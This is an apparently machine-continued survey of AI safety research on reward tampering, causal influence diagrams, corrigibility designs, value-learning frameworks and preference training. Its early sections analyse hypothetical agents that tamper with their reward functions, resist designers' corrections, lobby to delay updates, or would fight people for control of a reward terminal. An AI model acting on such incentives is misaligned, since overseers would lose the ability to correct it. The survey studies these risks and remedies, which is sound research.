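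The standard agent counts whatever reward it will receive, so it gets 2 more reward per step by flipping the switch than by leaving it alone. The other two agents score the future with their current reward function, an idea the paper traces to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. That function assigns −1 to a goal area containing all three objects, so neither agent aims for it.

The two agents differ in what they expect to do later. The paper calls the agent that plans around changes *TI-considering*, where TI stands for time-inconsistency, or pursuing one aim now and another later. This agent foresees that stepping on the rock switch would make it bring rocks, which its current reward function scores at −1 instead of 1, so it stays away. The *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would keep pursuing its current reward function whatever happened to the switches. It expects a score of 1 either way, so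 it neither seeks nor avoids the switch. These agents closely resemble the "realistic" and "ignorant" agents of 2016.

Suppose the designers change their minds about rocks and want to set the rock weight to +1 themselves. The TI-considering agent predicts that its score, by its current function, will fall from 1 to −1, so it has reason to stop them. The TI-ignoring agent predicts no loss and lets them do it, for the same reason that the accident in the last row of the table happens.

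A TI-ignoring agent doesn't resist correction, but it can still make the correction ineffective. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. It can predict that people want only a million diamonds and will try to change its reward function after that. A TI-ignoring agent starts the process anyway, because its current function rewards diamonds. By the time people change the function, the change can't stop the process.

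The training method may affect which of the two agents a designer gets. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will follow it with the best-looking action, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next. According to work by Orseau and Armstrong, which the paper cites, Q-learning may therefore produce agents that ignore changes, while SARSA may produce agents that take them into account.

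The grid also shows the limit of the path rule. If it held no rocks, the agent would gain nothing by flipping the rock switch, although the diagram would still contain the path from action to reward function to reward. With even one rock, the standard agent gains by tampering, because it can still collect the diamond as well. The number of rocks matters more in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post about the same work. In its grid, the agent can push a "reward-word" and then collect rocks instead of diamonds, but it gains by doing so only because rocks outnumber diamonds.

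### Three assumptions

In the diagram for the TI-considering agent, the first action is evaluated with the first reward function, so there is no longer a direct path from Θ₂ to reward. The longer path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃ remains. This path represents Omohundro's argument for goal preservation, since changing the next reward function changes the agent's next action and therefore the state that follows.

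The TI-ignoring agent expects its next action to follow the current reward function. In the diagram of its beliefs, the dotted arrow from Θ₂ to A₂ is therefore unnecessary. Removing it leaves no path from Θ₂ to any reward the agent cares about. In reality, the next action does depend on Θ₂, so representing this agent requires two diagrams, one of the world and one of the model it plans with.

The conclusion that the TI-ignoring agent has no reason to tamper depends on three assumptions about its reward function.

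- *Private* means that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The assumption fails if others can read it. When programs inspect one another's code before making a deal, for example, an agent might get better terms by changing its goal.
- *Uninformative* means that the reward function tells the agent nothing useful about the rest of the world. Suppose that designers lower the weight on diamonds because they have learned that the mine is unsafe. A later action could then usefully depend on the new weight, so the dotted arrow would have to stay.
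- *State-based* means that the current reward function scores the state of the world and not future reward functions. An agent rewarded for continuing to value diamonds would have a direct reason to protect that value.

Not all of these assumptions were new. The 2019 version states two of them in a footnote and credits the state-based one to the 2016 paper on self-modification. But the diagrams express each assumption as an arrow that must be absent, so a reader can check a proposed system for that arrow. In the earlier papers, the reader had to find the same conditions in the definitions of different mathematical objects.

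### Earlier proposals as design principles

Once Everitt and colleagues had represented the problems as paths in causal diagrams, they could compare remedies by how each one breaks the path. They found that nearly all use one of two methods.

The first approach is to evaluate the future with the *current* version of something the agent could change. Schmidhuber's proposal uses the current reward function. Hibbard's proposal, in which rewards depend on the agent's beliefs about the world, uses the current predictive model that produces those beliefs.

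This parallel led to a problem that Hibbard's agent shares with Schmidhuber's. Suppose one predictive model records 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes those numbers as input would then encourage the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world has changed. A belief-based agent that considers such changes to the model may therefore try to preserve it, just as other agents protect their reward function. Under assumptions like the three above, an agent that ignores these changes does not have that goal.

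The second method bases rewards on a fact that the agent cannot influence. In *direct learning*, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and human feedback as evidence about it. Another design evaluates outcomes using the reward function that people would have taught the agent if it had followed a known safe policy, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating the feedback it actually gets. Both designs avoid time-inconsistency, but the unknown fact is hard to specify and the calculations require a lot of computation.

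Only rewards based on the full history of actions and observations use neither method. Dewey's observation-utility maximizer is one such agent. The paper shows that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, a history-based reward function can avoid input tampering by rewarding only that policy. In a version of the grid with input tampering, the agent sees four tiles at a time and can stick fake diamonds onto its view, up to one per tile. A suitable reward function rewards the agent only if it moves one step up and one to the right, then stops. Anyone who could write that function could program the route directly, so the result proves that a solution exists but doesn't provide a practical one.

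The translation also made it possible to combine proposals. An agent can score its current beliefs with its current reward function and ignore future changes to either. If the assumptions hold, this removes both kinds of tampering from its instrumental goals. The reward function can still go wrong if it interprets the agent's beliefs incorrectly, and the diagrams don't help designers choose good rewards.

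The acknowledgments in the 2019 version include Hibbard, who had objected to the restatement of his idea in 2016. This shows that he discussed the work, but not that he accepted the new restatement.

### Armstrong's mapping

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Orseau, Leike and Legg, 2020) presents a related framework for an agent that learns its reward function while it acts, and so may be able to influence what it learns. The framework's central object is a *learning process*, which takes a complete history of actions and observations and gives the probability that each possible reward function is the correct one.

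Armstrong worked out how the two frameworks correspond. He first had to generalize his own so that rewards and learning processes also applied to unfinished histories. He then divided each observation into a state, which the reward function scores, and data, which gives information about what the reward function should be. After these changes, the main parts of the two frameworks matched.

| Role | *Pitfalls* | Reward tampering |
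|---|---|---|
| Turns evidence into a reward function | The learning process | A fixed rule for estimating the reward function from data |
| Produces the evidence | The environment | The environment together with the user's true reward function |

The two frameworks match more closely when learning is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the agent can learn which reward function is correct but cannot change which one it is. Each framework then has a pair of objects that together determine the observations and the correct reward function. In *Pitfalls*, the pair is the environment and a rule that specifies the correct reward function for each environment. In the reward tampering framework, it is the environment and the user's true reward function. Armstrong found that the pairs are equivalent as wholes, but their corresponding members are not. His environment contains more information than the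 other framework's, and his rule contains less than the user's true reward function.

Suppose a user wants tea and will say so when asked. In the reward tampering framework, the wish for tea is part of the user's reward function, and the environment turns that wish into the spoken answer. In *Pitfalls*, the environment already determines that this user will answer "tea", and the separate rule specifies only that tea is the right goal in a world where the user would give that answer.

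Results about what the agent will observe and which goal it should infer can therefore carry over from one framework to the other. A statement such as "the agent knows its environment but not what the user wants" needs more careful translation. In *Pitfalls*, an agent that fully knew its environment would also know what the user was going to say, so matching the term "environment" in one framework with the same term in the other would mistranslate the statement.

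### Drawing whole safety frameworks

The reward tampering diagrams were part of a wider effort at DeepMind. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Kumar and colleagues drew 13 diagrams covering ordinary reinforcement learning and most of the prominent proposals for safe advanced AI. They wanted to make the proposals easier to compare, since each had its own concepts and assumptions.

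The best example compares two ways for an agent to learn what a person wants. In *reward modeling*, people give feedback on the agent's behavior, and a model trained on that feedback assigns the agent's rewards. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a person and an agent act in the same environment and share one reward function, which only the person knows. The two causal diagrams look much alike if one reads the person's actions as feedback, but their arrows differ. In the cooperative framework, the person's preferences determine the rewards directly, and the agent may never find out how much reward it earned. In reward modeling, preferences affect rewards only through the feedback, so an agent that influences the feedback can influence its rewards.

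Causal diagrams also connected reward tampering with the problem of self-fulfilling predictions. If a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless within a week, the prediction may bankrupt the company and so come true. The diagram shows this as a path from the prediction, through its effect on the company, to the system's reward for accuracy. One proposed remedy removes the path by rewarding the system for accurately predicting what would have happened if nobody had read its answer.

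A modeler still has to decide what gets its own node. A Markov decision process can be drawn with the reward function inside the state or as a separate node, and both drawings may be accurate, but only the separate node makes reward function tampering visible. The diagrams are therefore better for analyzing a risk someone has already identified than for discovering a new one.

Everitt and colleagues also listed problems that their approach handles badly. Diagrams of ideal agents give little prominence to mistakes caused by limited computing power, or to inputs designed to fool a system. An agent that breaks down into something less goal-directed is hard to draw. Eric Drexler's proposal to replace a single powerful agent with many narrow AI services is also hard to draw, because the services together do not behave like one agent.

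### One diagram for a safe agent and an unsafe one

Koen Holtman, an independent researcher, found a more serious gap when he tried to use the diagrams for his own design. His paper *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes an agent with an input terminal through which people can replace its reward function. Such an agent would ordinarily have a reason to control what people enter and may try to do so, so Holtman adds a balancing term to its reward whenever the function changes. The term equals the reward the agent could have expected under the old function minus the reward it can expect under the new one.

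He tested the idea in a simulated car factory. At first, a petrol car is worth 2 points and an electric car 1. After the agent's sixth action, people update the reward function so that a petrol car is worth −2 points. At each step, the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay to the update. If three steps remain when the update arrives and there is no discounting, the agent could have earned 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 points under the old function and can now earn 3 × 10 × 1 = 30, so it receives 30 points in compensation. Its total is 60 with or without the update, so it gains nothing by lobbying. In the simulations, the agent with this compensation never lobbied. An agent without it lobbied whenever lobbying was effective enough and, with the most lobbying power, prevented the update.

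Holtman then drew a causal influence diagram of his agent and found that it described the unsafe agent equally well. Both agents' rewards depend on the same variables, and only the formula at the reward node differs. The diagram shows which variables affect which, but not how. Both agents therefore have a path from the terminal to the reward, although a term in the safe agent's formula exactly cancels its effect. This limits the path rule in practice, because the diagram cannot rule out an incentive even when the formula has removed it.

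*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) solves the problem with two diagrams. A *learning world* diagram shows how the agent interacts with its surroundings and gathers data. A *planning world* diagram shows the imagined world in which the agent works out its best action. The agent then performs that action in the learning world. The designer can deliberately make the planning world inaccurate.

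In Holtman's example, a paperclip-making agent can either make 10 clips now or take over the terminal and enter a reward function that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at every step. If the planning world is as accurate as possible, taking over the terminal brings a reward of 0 now and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at the next step, so the agent would fight people for control of it even with a 1 percent chance of success. Holtman redraws the arrows so that the reward function in force at the start determines every later reward in the planning world. Taking over the terminal then brings no extra reward, while making clips brings 10. The safety property is visible in the diagram because no path to reward passes through the terminal's future signals.

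Holtman states that the new agent behaves exactly like the one from 2020. A reader can see from the new construction why the agent leaves the terminal's signal alone, whereas the 2020 construction needed pages of proof. The new agent also plans as if its reward function would never change, as the TI-ignoring agent does. Holtman contrasted his method with earlier work that used one diagram per agent, although the 2019 reward tampering paper already had separate diagrams of reality and belief for that case.

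Agents that ignore upcoming changes can behave strangely. In another simulation, the factory could pause production to build extra machinery for petrol cars. The safe agent did this one step before the update and never used the machinery. Holtman called this "bureaucratic blindness" and compared it to a government agency that applies its current policy until the day the policy changes.

A further simulation shows that the missing path may guarantee little. In it, people sabotage the machinery for petrol cars if they find that the terminal does not work. The agent imagines a future in which entering a new reward function has no effect, so people turn to sabotage, and it has reason to delay them by lobbying. The same lobbying delays the update in the real world. The supposedly safe agent did lobby at intermediate levels of lobbying power, from 0.4 to 0.8 steps of delay per action. As its diagram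 implies, it had no goal concerning the terminal's signal, but it interfered with the update as a side effect of trying to delay the sabotage.

### The premise that all the frameworks share

Translating an account of reward tampering into a causal diagram can preserve its mistakes as well as its theorems. Accounts of wireheading from AIXI onward mostly concern agents that choose whatever they expect to score highest, and causal influence diagrams build in this assumption through their utility nodes. Some alignment researchers reject the assumption for trained systems. They think reward strengthens whatever computations preceded it, and the resulting system need not care about reward at all. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting diamonds might come to value diamonds. If it learned only later that it had a reward function, it would have no obvious reason to tamper with that function.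 One critic guessed that nearly all the key claims in Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper on value reinforcement learning are wrong.

Defenders of the concern agree that the definition of a reinforcement learning agent does not imply that it seeks control of its reward. They worry that training cannot penalize a system that does. A system that pursues the reward process itself will earn at least as much reward in training as an equally capable one that pursues the intended task, so no feedback will favor the second. The critics answer that values formed early may persist once the agent understands its training, so the order of events matters. The defenders doubt that order makes much difference in large neural networks.

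Everitt and colleagues had already given a more modest defense in their paper on safety frameworks. They called an agent's utility "a kind of fiction", since a system may receive no rewards once its training has ended. They argued that what matters is whether treating the system as if it maximized reward predicts its behavior. The reward tampering paper likewise presents incentives as a guide to what agents will do as they become more capable, and notes that behavior also depends on the training algorithm, the data and chance.

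This defense protects the theorems by making them conditional, but the critics' objection still limits how useful they are. If several frameworks all assume that agents maximize reward, their agreement about tampering is no evidence for that assumption. The objection also weakens the remedies, because a missing path rules out a reason to tamper only if the agent pursues the quantity in the diagram. A trained system with some other goal might tamper for reasons the diagram omits, or leave its reward alone even when the diagram contains a path. Whether trained systems maximize reward can be tested by experiments on them, but not by further translation between frameworks.

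### Later use

Some researchers used the diagrams in their work, but the field did not adopt them as a common language. Holtman adopted them in 2020, partly hoping to unify frameworks, then extended the notation when it proved too coarse. Others later used the diagrams to define shutdown formally. Scopus, a citation database, lists 50 citations of the journal version of Everitt and colleagues, but this count does not distinguish papers that use the diagrams from those that only mention the problem.

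Even people who had worked on the translation went on using other frameworks. In 2020, several of them used a modified Markov decision process, in which the agent can corrupt its feedback, to describe tampering, and built a simulation platform based on it. Marcus Hutter, an author of both versions of the reward tampering paper, also co-wrote *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* with Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne in 2022. That paper analyzes an idealized agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. If people send a large reward when they are satisfied with the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can prove it wrong. The paper tries to explain why an agent uncertain about its goal might come to pursue reward, whereas the diagrams assume that it does, and this may be one reason the paper uses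 a different formalism.

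## One model for many kinds of human feedback: the case of value learning

A causal diagram can show that people's preferences affect an agent's rewards through feedback, but not how a preference leads to a particular piece of feedback. Frameworks for value learning differ mainly in how they model that step. In 2020, three researchers proposed one formula to cover most of these frameworks.

### Three starting points

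Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the observed behavior was optimal and characterized every reward function that would make it so. There are usually many, including one that assigns 0 to everything, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

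In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) saw two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that adopted a person's reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself, when it should get coffee for the person. That is easy to fix. The harder problem is that the method assumes the person is simply doing the task. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot, which would learn more if the person explained the steps and showed it where the spare supplies are.

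In their cooperative game, the person and the robot share a reward function, but only the person knows it. The robot starts with only a probability for each candidate reward function. The game gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though neither teaching nor learning is an explicit goal.

In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, a person who thinks only about the first round makes two staples, worth 1.02 in total. A robot that expects such demonstrations infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second.

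Making only staples earns 92(1 − θ) over both rounds, and the mixed plan earns 51. By symmetry, making only paperclips earns 92θ, so the mixed plan is best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. So a person's best demonstration can differ from an expert's, even when the robot expects an expert demonstration. In a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions, robots also learned more from teaching demonstrations than from expert ones.

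Reward modeling starts from tasks that people can recognize when done but may be unable to demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward function that predicted the answers, while an agent trained on the predicted rewards. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions, which took them between 30 minutes and 5 hours per experiment.

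| Framework | What the person does | What researchers take as given |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Performs the task | The person acts optimally, or nearly so, and ignores the robot |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Acts alongside the robot | The person knows the reward function and considers what the robot will learn |
| Reward modeling from comparisons | Chooses between clips | The person can recognize better behavior, and errs more often when two clips are close in value |

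The researchers knew how their frameworks were related. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to a person who demonstrates like an expert. Christiano and colleagues remarked that their method could be seen as a cooperative game in which the person can only state preferences.

### Reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating every kind of feedback as a choice. A modeler first specifies the set C of options the person had, including options nobody mentioned. A *grounding function* ψ then maps each option to robot behavior, because rewards apply to behavior and not to words or button presses. If r is the reward function, the person chooses option c with probability

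P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c'))),

where the sum runs over every option c' in C. The number β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option.

Psychologists and economists already used this exponential model, as did Christiano and colleagues. Jeon and colleagues justify it by supposing that people settle for options that are good enough. Of all the probability distributions with the same average shortfall from the best option, the exponential one has the greatest entropy, so using it adds no further assumption about how people err.

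The new part was a recipe for feedback that does not look like a choice.

| Feedback | Options | Behavior that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two runs shown | The runs themselves |
| Demonstration | Every run the person could have shown | The runs themselves |
| Correction, such as pushing a robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new point |
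| Switching off | Switch off or do nothing | Staying still from then on, or finishing the planned run |
| Praise or punishment | Praise or punish | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any run that fits the instruction, with equal probability |

The options a person did not choose also give information about what the person wants. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have given a different instruction. For language, the formula is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how listeners make such inferences.

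### Updating a belief from two kinds of feedback

Suppose a robot can walk around a rug or across it, and is unsure which of two reward functions a person has. If the person wants to protect the rug, walking around is worth 2 and walking across is worth 1. If the person wants to save time, these values are reversed. Stopping partway is worth 0 in both cases. The robot initially assigns probability 0.5 to each reward function, and β = 1.

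The person first compares the two routes and prefers the one around the rug. Someone who wants to protect the rug does this with probability e²/(e² + e¹) = 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73, and someone who wants to save time does it with probability 0.27. Since the robot began by treating the two goals as equally likely, it now assigns them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

Later the robot starts across the rug and the person switches it off. The person chose between stopping the robot, worth 0, and letting it finish crossing. Someone protecting the rug would switch it off with probability e⁰/(e⁰ + e¹) ≈ 0.27, and someone saving time would do so with probability e⁰/(e⁰ + e²) ≈ 0.12.

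| Person's aim | Starting belief | Probability of preferring the route around | Updated belief | Probability of switching off | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the rug | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Save time | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Switching off is unlikely in either case, but it is more than twice as likely if the person wants to protect the rug. Multiplying each belief by the probability of switching off in that case gives 0.197 and 0.032, and dividing each by their sum gives the final beliefs. The calculation assumes the two pieces of feedback are independent once the reward function is fixed.

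If the person had let the robot finish and then punished it, the effect on the robot's belief would depend on which route the person had expected. If they had expected the route around, the punishment would amount to a second comparison of the two routes and raise the robot's belief from 0.73 to 0.88. But the robot can only guess which route they had expected.

A robot can also use the formula to decide which kind of feedback to request. In eight simulated grids, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most informative early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons later. Two earlier groups had chosen that order by hand. Jeon and colleagues also noticed that a person's choice of feedback is itself evidence, since someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it or give it an instruction.

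### What did not fit

Jeon and colleagues acknowledged that some kinds of feedback fit only after "slightly modifying their original methods". For example, the original work on switching off used a game with a single move, which they extended to longer runs.

Jeon and colleagues changed the meaning of another method more substantially. With this method, a robot that finds an untrodden carpet in a room can infer that people avoid walking on it. The original version adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the room's present state. The new version averages the rewards of those pasts and takes the exponential of the result. Suppose one state could have come from two pasts, worth 3 and −1, and another state from a single past worth 2. If each past has a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, the original version gives the states weights of e³ + e⁻¹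 ≈ 20.5 and e² ≈ 7.4, so the first has a probability of 73 percent. In the new version, the first state's weight is only e¹ ≈ 2.7 and its probability is 27 percent. Jeon and colleagues noted that the two versions would agree only if a linear function replaced the exponential.

The proposal also covers only part of the cooperative game. The formula describes how a person chooses given a reward function, but not how the person takes into account what the robot will learn. If each option stands for the items the person makes, the formula treats making one paperclip and one staple at θ = 0.49 as a slight error, even though the person was teaching. Whether this matters depends on what the robot and the person expect of each other. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that takes a teacher's behavior literally does better than a robot that assumes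 a person is teaching when they are not. A designer who cannot tell which kind of person the robot will meet therefore has some reason to use the literal model.

### Two later studies of mixed feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that score groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. They used ten simulated tasks, including walking and highway driving. For most kinds of feedback, each dataset had 10,000 segments of 50 steps, and they repeated the experiments with five datasets. A program generated all the feedback from the true rewards or from expert agents.

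They followed reward-rational choice only for feedback that ranks one thing above another. This included demonstrations, but they compared each one with random behavior instead of with every run the person could have shown. For ratings and descriptions, they trained the reward function to predict the scores directly.

Other kinds of feedback often did as well as comparisons or better. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions were generally the most effective, though they would be hard to collect from people. To combine all six kinds, Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each and averaged their predictions. The combination matched the best single kind on one running task but did no better than the average single kind on a walking task.

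In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) returned to the idea of inferring one reward function from everything the person does. They credited reward-rational choice with giving different kinds of feedback a common interpretation, but noted that it "does not by itself yield a scalable method". Exact updating, as in the rug example, becomes impractical when there are too many candidate reward functions to list. Their method instead uses variational inference, which replaces the exact belief with a simpler distribution fitted to the evidence.

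They kept the exponential formula for comparisons and applied it to demonstrations one action at a time, using each action's long-run value. For the other two kinds of feedback they wrote new models:

- A *rating* depends on which thresholds the run's value falls between, after allowing for noise. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced.
- A *stop* becomes more likely as the robot's mistakes accumulate, and older mistakes count for less. The moment at which the person intervenes is therefore evidence too.

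The table shows how well agents performed after training on the learned reward functions, averaged over ten runs. A score of 0 matches random behavior, and 100 matches an agent trained on the true rewards.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
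| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

The results in the last column benefit from more total feedback. When Baur and colleagues held the total fixed, mixtures still matched or beat the best single kind on the three control tasks, but on the grids a single informative kind often did better. Joint inference itself made a large difference. When they trained separate models and averaged them, as in the 2025 study, the scores were 54.9 on the cliff grid and 59.9 on the landing task.

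These two studies are modest evidence that the proposal changed research. Both built on it, and the second adopted its central idea that all feedback reflects one hidden reward function. But neither used its formula for everything, and three people worked on both studies. Baur and colleagues also cite robotics work by Mehta and Losey that used reward-rational choice to combine demonstrations, corrections and preferences, although the designers still had to decide how much each should count. Most work on mixed feedback still combines only demonstrations and comparisons.

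### Whether people choose this way

Simulated feedback cannot show whether the exponential model describes people. The model implies that people almost never make mistakes when the stakes are high. If β = 1 and two runs are worth 10 and 0, a person would choose the worse run about once in 22,000 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues thought this was unrealistic, so they assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which keeps the error rate at 5 percent or more.

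Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object more broadly that the relationship between what people want and what they do is too complex for any simple model to capture fully. Learning that relationship from data along with the reward function is not enough, because behavior alone cannot separate the two. A person who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Rohin Shah, who had tried this approach, told the podcast AXRP (2020) that the learned planner and reward together reproduced the right behavior, but that the reward was arbitrary and agents that pursued it earned about zero on average. Shah's group had to add further information to get useful results.

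Mixed feedback offers some protection against a wrong model. In two of the grids, Baur and colleagues corrupted one kind of feedback at a time without adjusting the learning method to account for it. With all four kinds available, agents kept at least 90 percent of their score when the comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted, but only 38 to 50 percent when the demonstrations were.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, raise a different problem, which is that people often choose things as a means to something else. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like them, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. In the second case, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream.

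They show how badly a small confusion of this kind can turn out. In their example, an agent leaves a common state worth 0, passes through an intermediate state worth −1, reaches a goal worth M, and returns to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state forever. Suppose M = 100 and the agent spends an average of 98 steps in the common state. A full cycle then takes 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward function assigns 5 to the intermediate state, because people favored runs that reached it. The cycle then appears to earn 1.05 per step and staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 5, so the agent stays there and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

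Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by later subtracting any bonus it gives, but a reward function that only scores states does not do this. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people judge single steps partly by the future they anticipate, the standard method can learn each state's long-run value instead of its reward. Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of a ladder instead of finishing the level.

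Reward-rational choice can accommodate this objection in principle, because the model of people that Marklund and colleagues use is itself an exponential choice model, with anticipated future reward added to the value of each run. But a modeler would then have to separate the anticipated reward from the value of the run itself, and in their example even a slight mixture of the two leads to the worst result.

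The reward may remain undetermined even if the model of people is correct. Skalse and colleagues unify kinds of feedback in another way, by ordering them by ambiguity. One source is strictly less ambiguous than another if it distinguishes every pair of reward functions that the other does, and at least one more. A designer can use this order to work out how much a source could ever reveal, and the exponential formula to help interpret what it does reveal. Combining sources resolves an ambiguity only if at least one of them can distinguish the reward functions in question. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found that, for slightly random decision-makers, demonstrations of the same goal in sufficiently different environments are one such combination.

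### The case for assistance games

Researchers now usually call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and its generalizations *assistance games*. In 2020, Shah and co-authors argued that these games allow useful behavior that reward learning does not. In reward learning, one part of a system estimates the reward function and another acts on the estimate. In an assistance game, a single policy does both, so the robot can plan around what it expects to learn. For example, a kitchen robot that doesn't know which pie someone wants could make the pastry first and ask about the filling when the person gets home.

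Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, add that assistance games remove incentives for deception that RLHF can create. They also concede the main practical objection, that researchers had explored these games only in simple settings. Larger games require an accurate model of the person and good decisions under uncertainty, and the paper presents a method intended to scale to them. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly.

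Other researchers reply by questioning the premises. Some alignment researchers point out that deep learning searches for a program that scores well in training, so even if the designers set up the training as an assistance game, the resulting program may not reason about its uncertainty as the theory requires. Others doubt that people have a complete reward function, since their preferences are clear only in familiar situations. A robot with a wrong model of the person can also become confident of the wrong goal in either framework. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, avoid estimating a reward function.

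The frameworks have stayed separate even though many of the same people work on them. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Joar Skalse among the researchers in that area. Russell co-wrote the 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, and Skalse led the work on ordering feedback by ambiguity. Dragan co-wrote the papers on the 2016 game and reward-rational choice, and has since worked on scaling assistance games and assisting people without inferring rewards.

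## Proofs that two preference-training methods are the same or different

Developers of language models rely heavily on one kind of feedback from the previous section, a person's choice between two responses. RLHF uses these choices in two stages, first fitting a reward function to them and then training the model to earn the reward. In 2023 a group at Stanford proved that a single stage could reach the same ideal result. Researchers have since proposed dozens of related methods and published several proofs about which of them differ only in notation.

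### From RLHF to direct preference optimization

The policy here is the language model itself, which gives each response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). Training starts from a *reference policy* π_ref, usually a model that has already learned to imitate good responses. To fit the reward function r, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which is the exponential choice model for two options. A person then prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

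σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the rewards differ by 1, people choose the better response 73 percent of the time, as in the rug example.

In the second stage, developers train the policy to maximize

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the responses that π produces. It is 0 when π and π_ref are identical and grows as they differ more. The number β now sets the strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the model's responses close to those for which the reward function is accurate.

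Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A 10 percent of the time and B 90 percent. A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and β = 1.

| Policy | Chance of A | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Best compromise | 23% | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Always A | 100% | 1.00 | 2.30 | −1.30 |

The best compromise has an exact formula, which was known before 2023:

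π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why π* is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the second-stage objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is 0 only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. In the example, Z = 0.1e + 0.9 ≈ 1.17, and A has probability 0.27/1.17 ≈ 23 percent.

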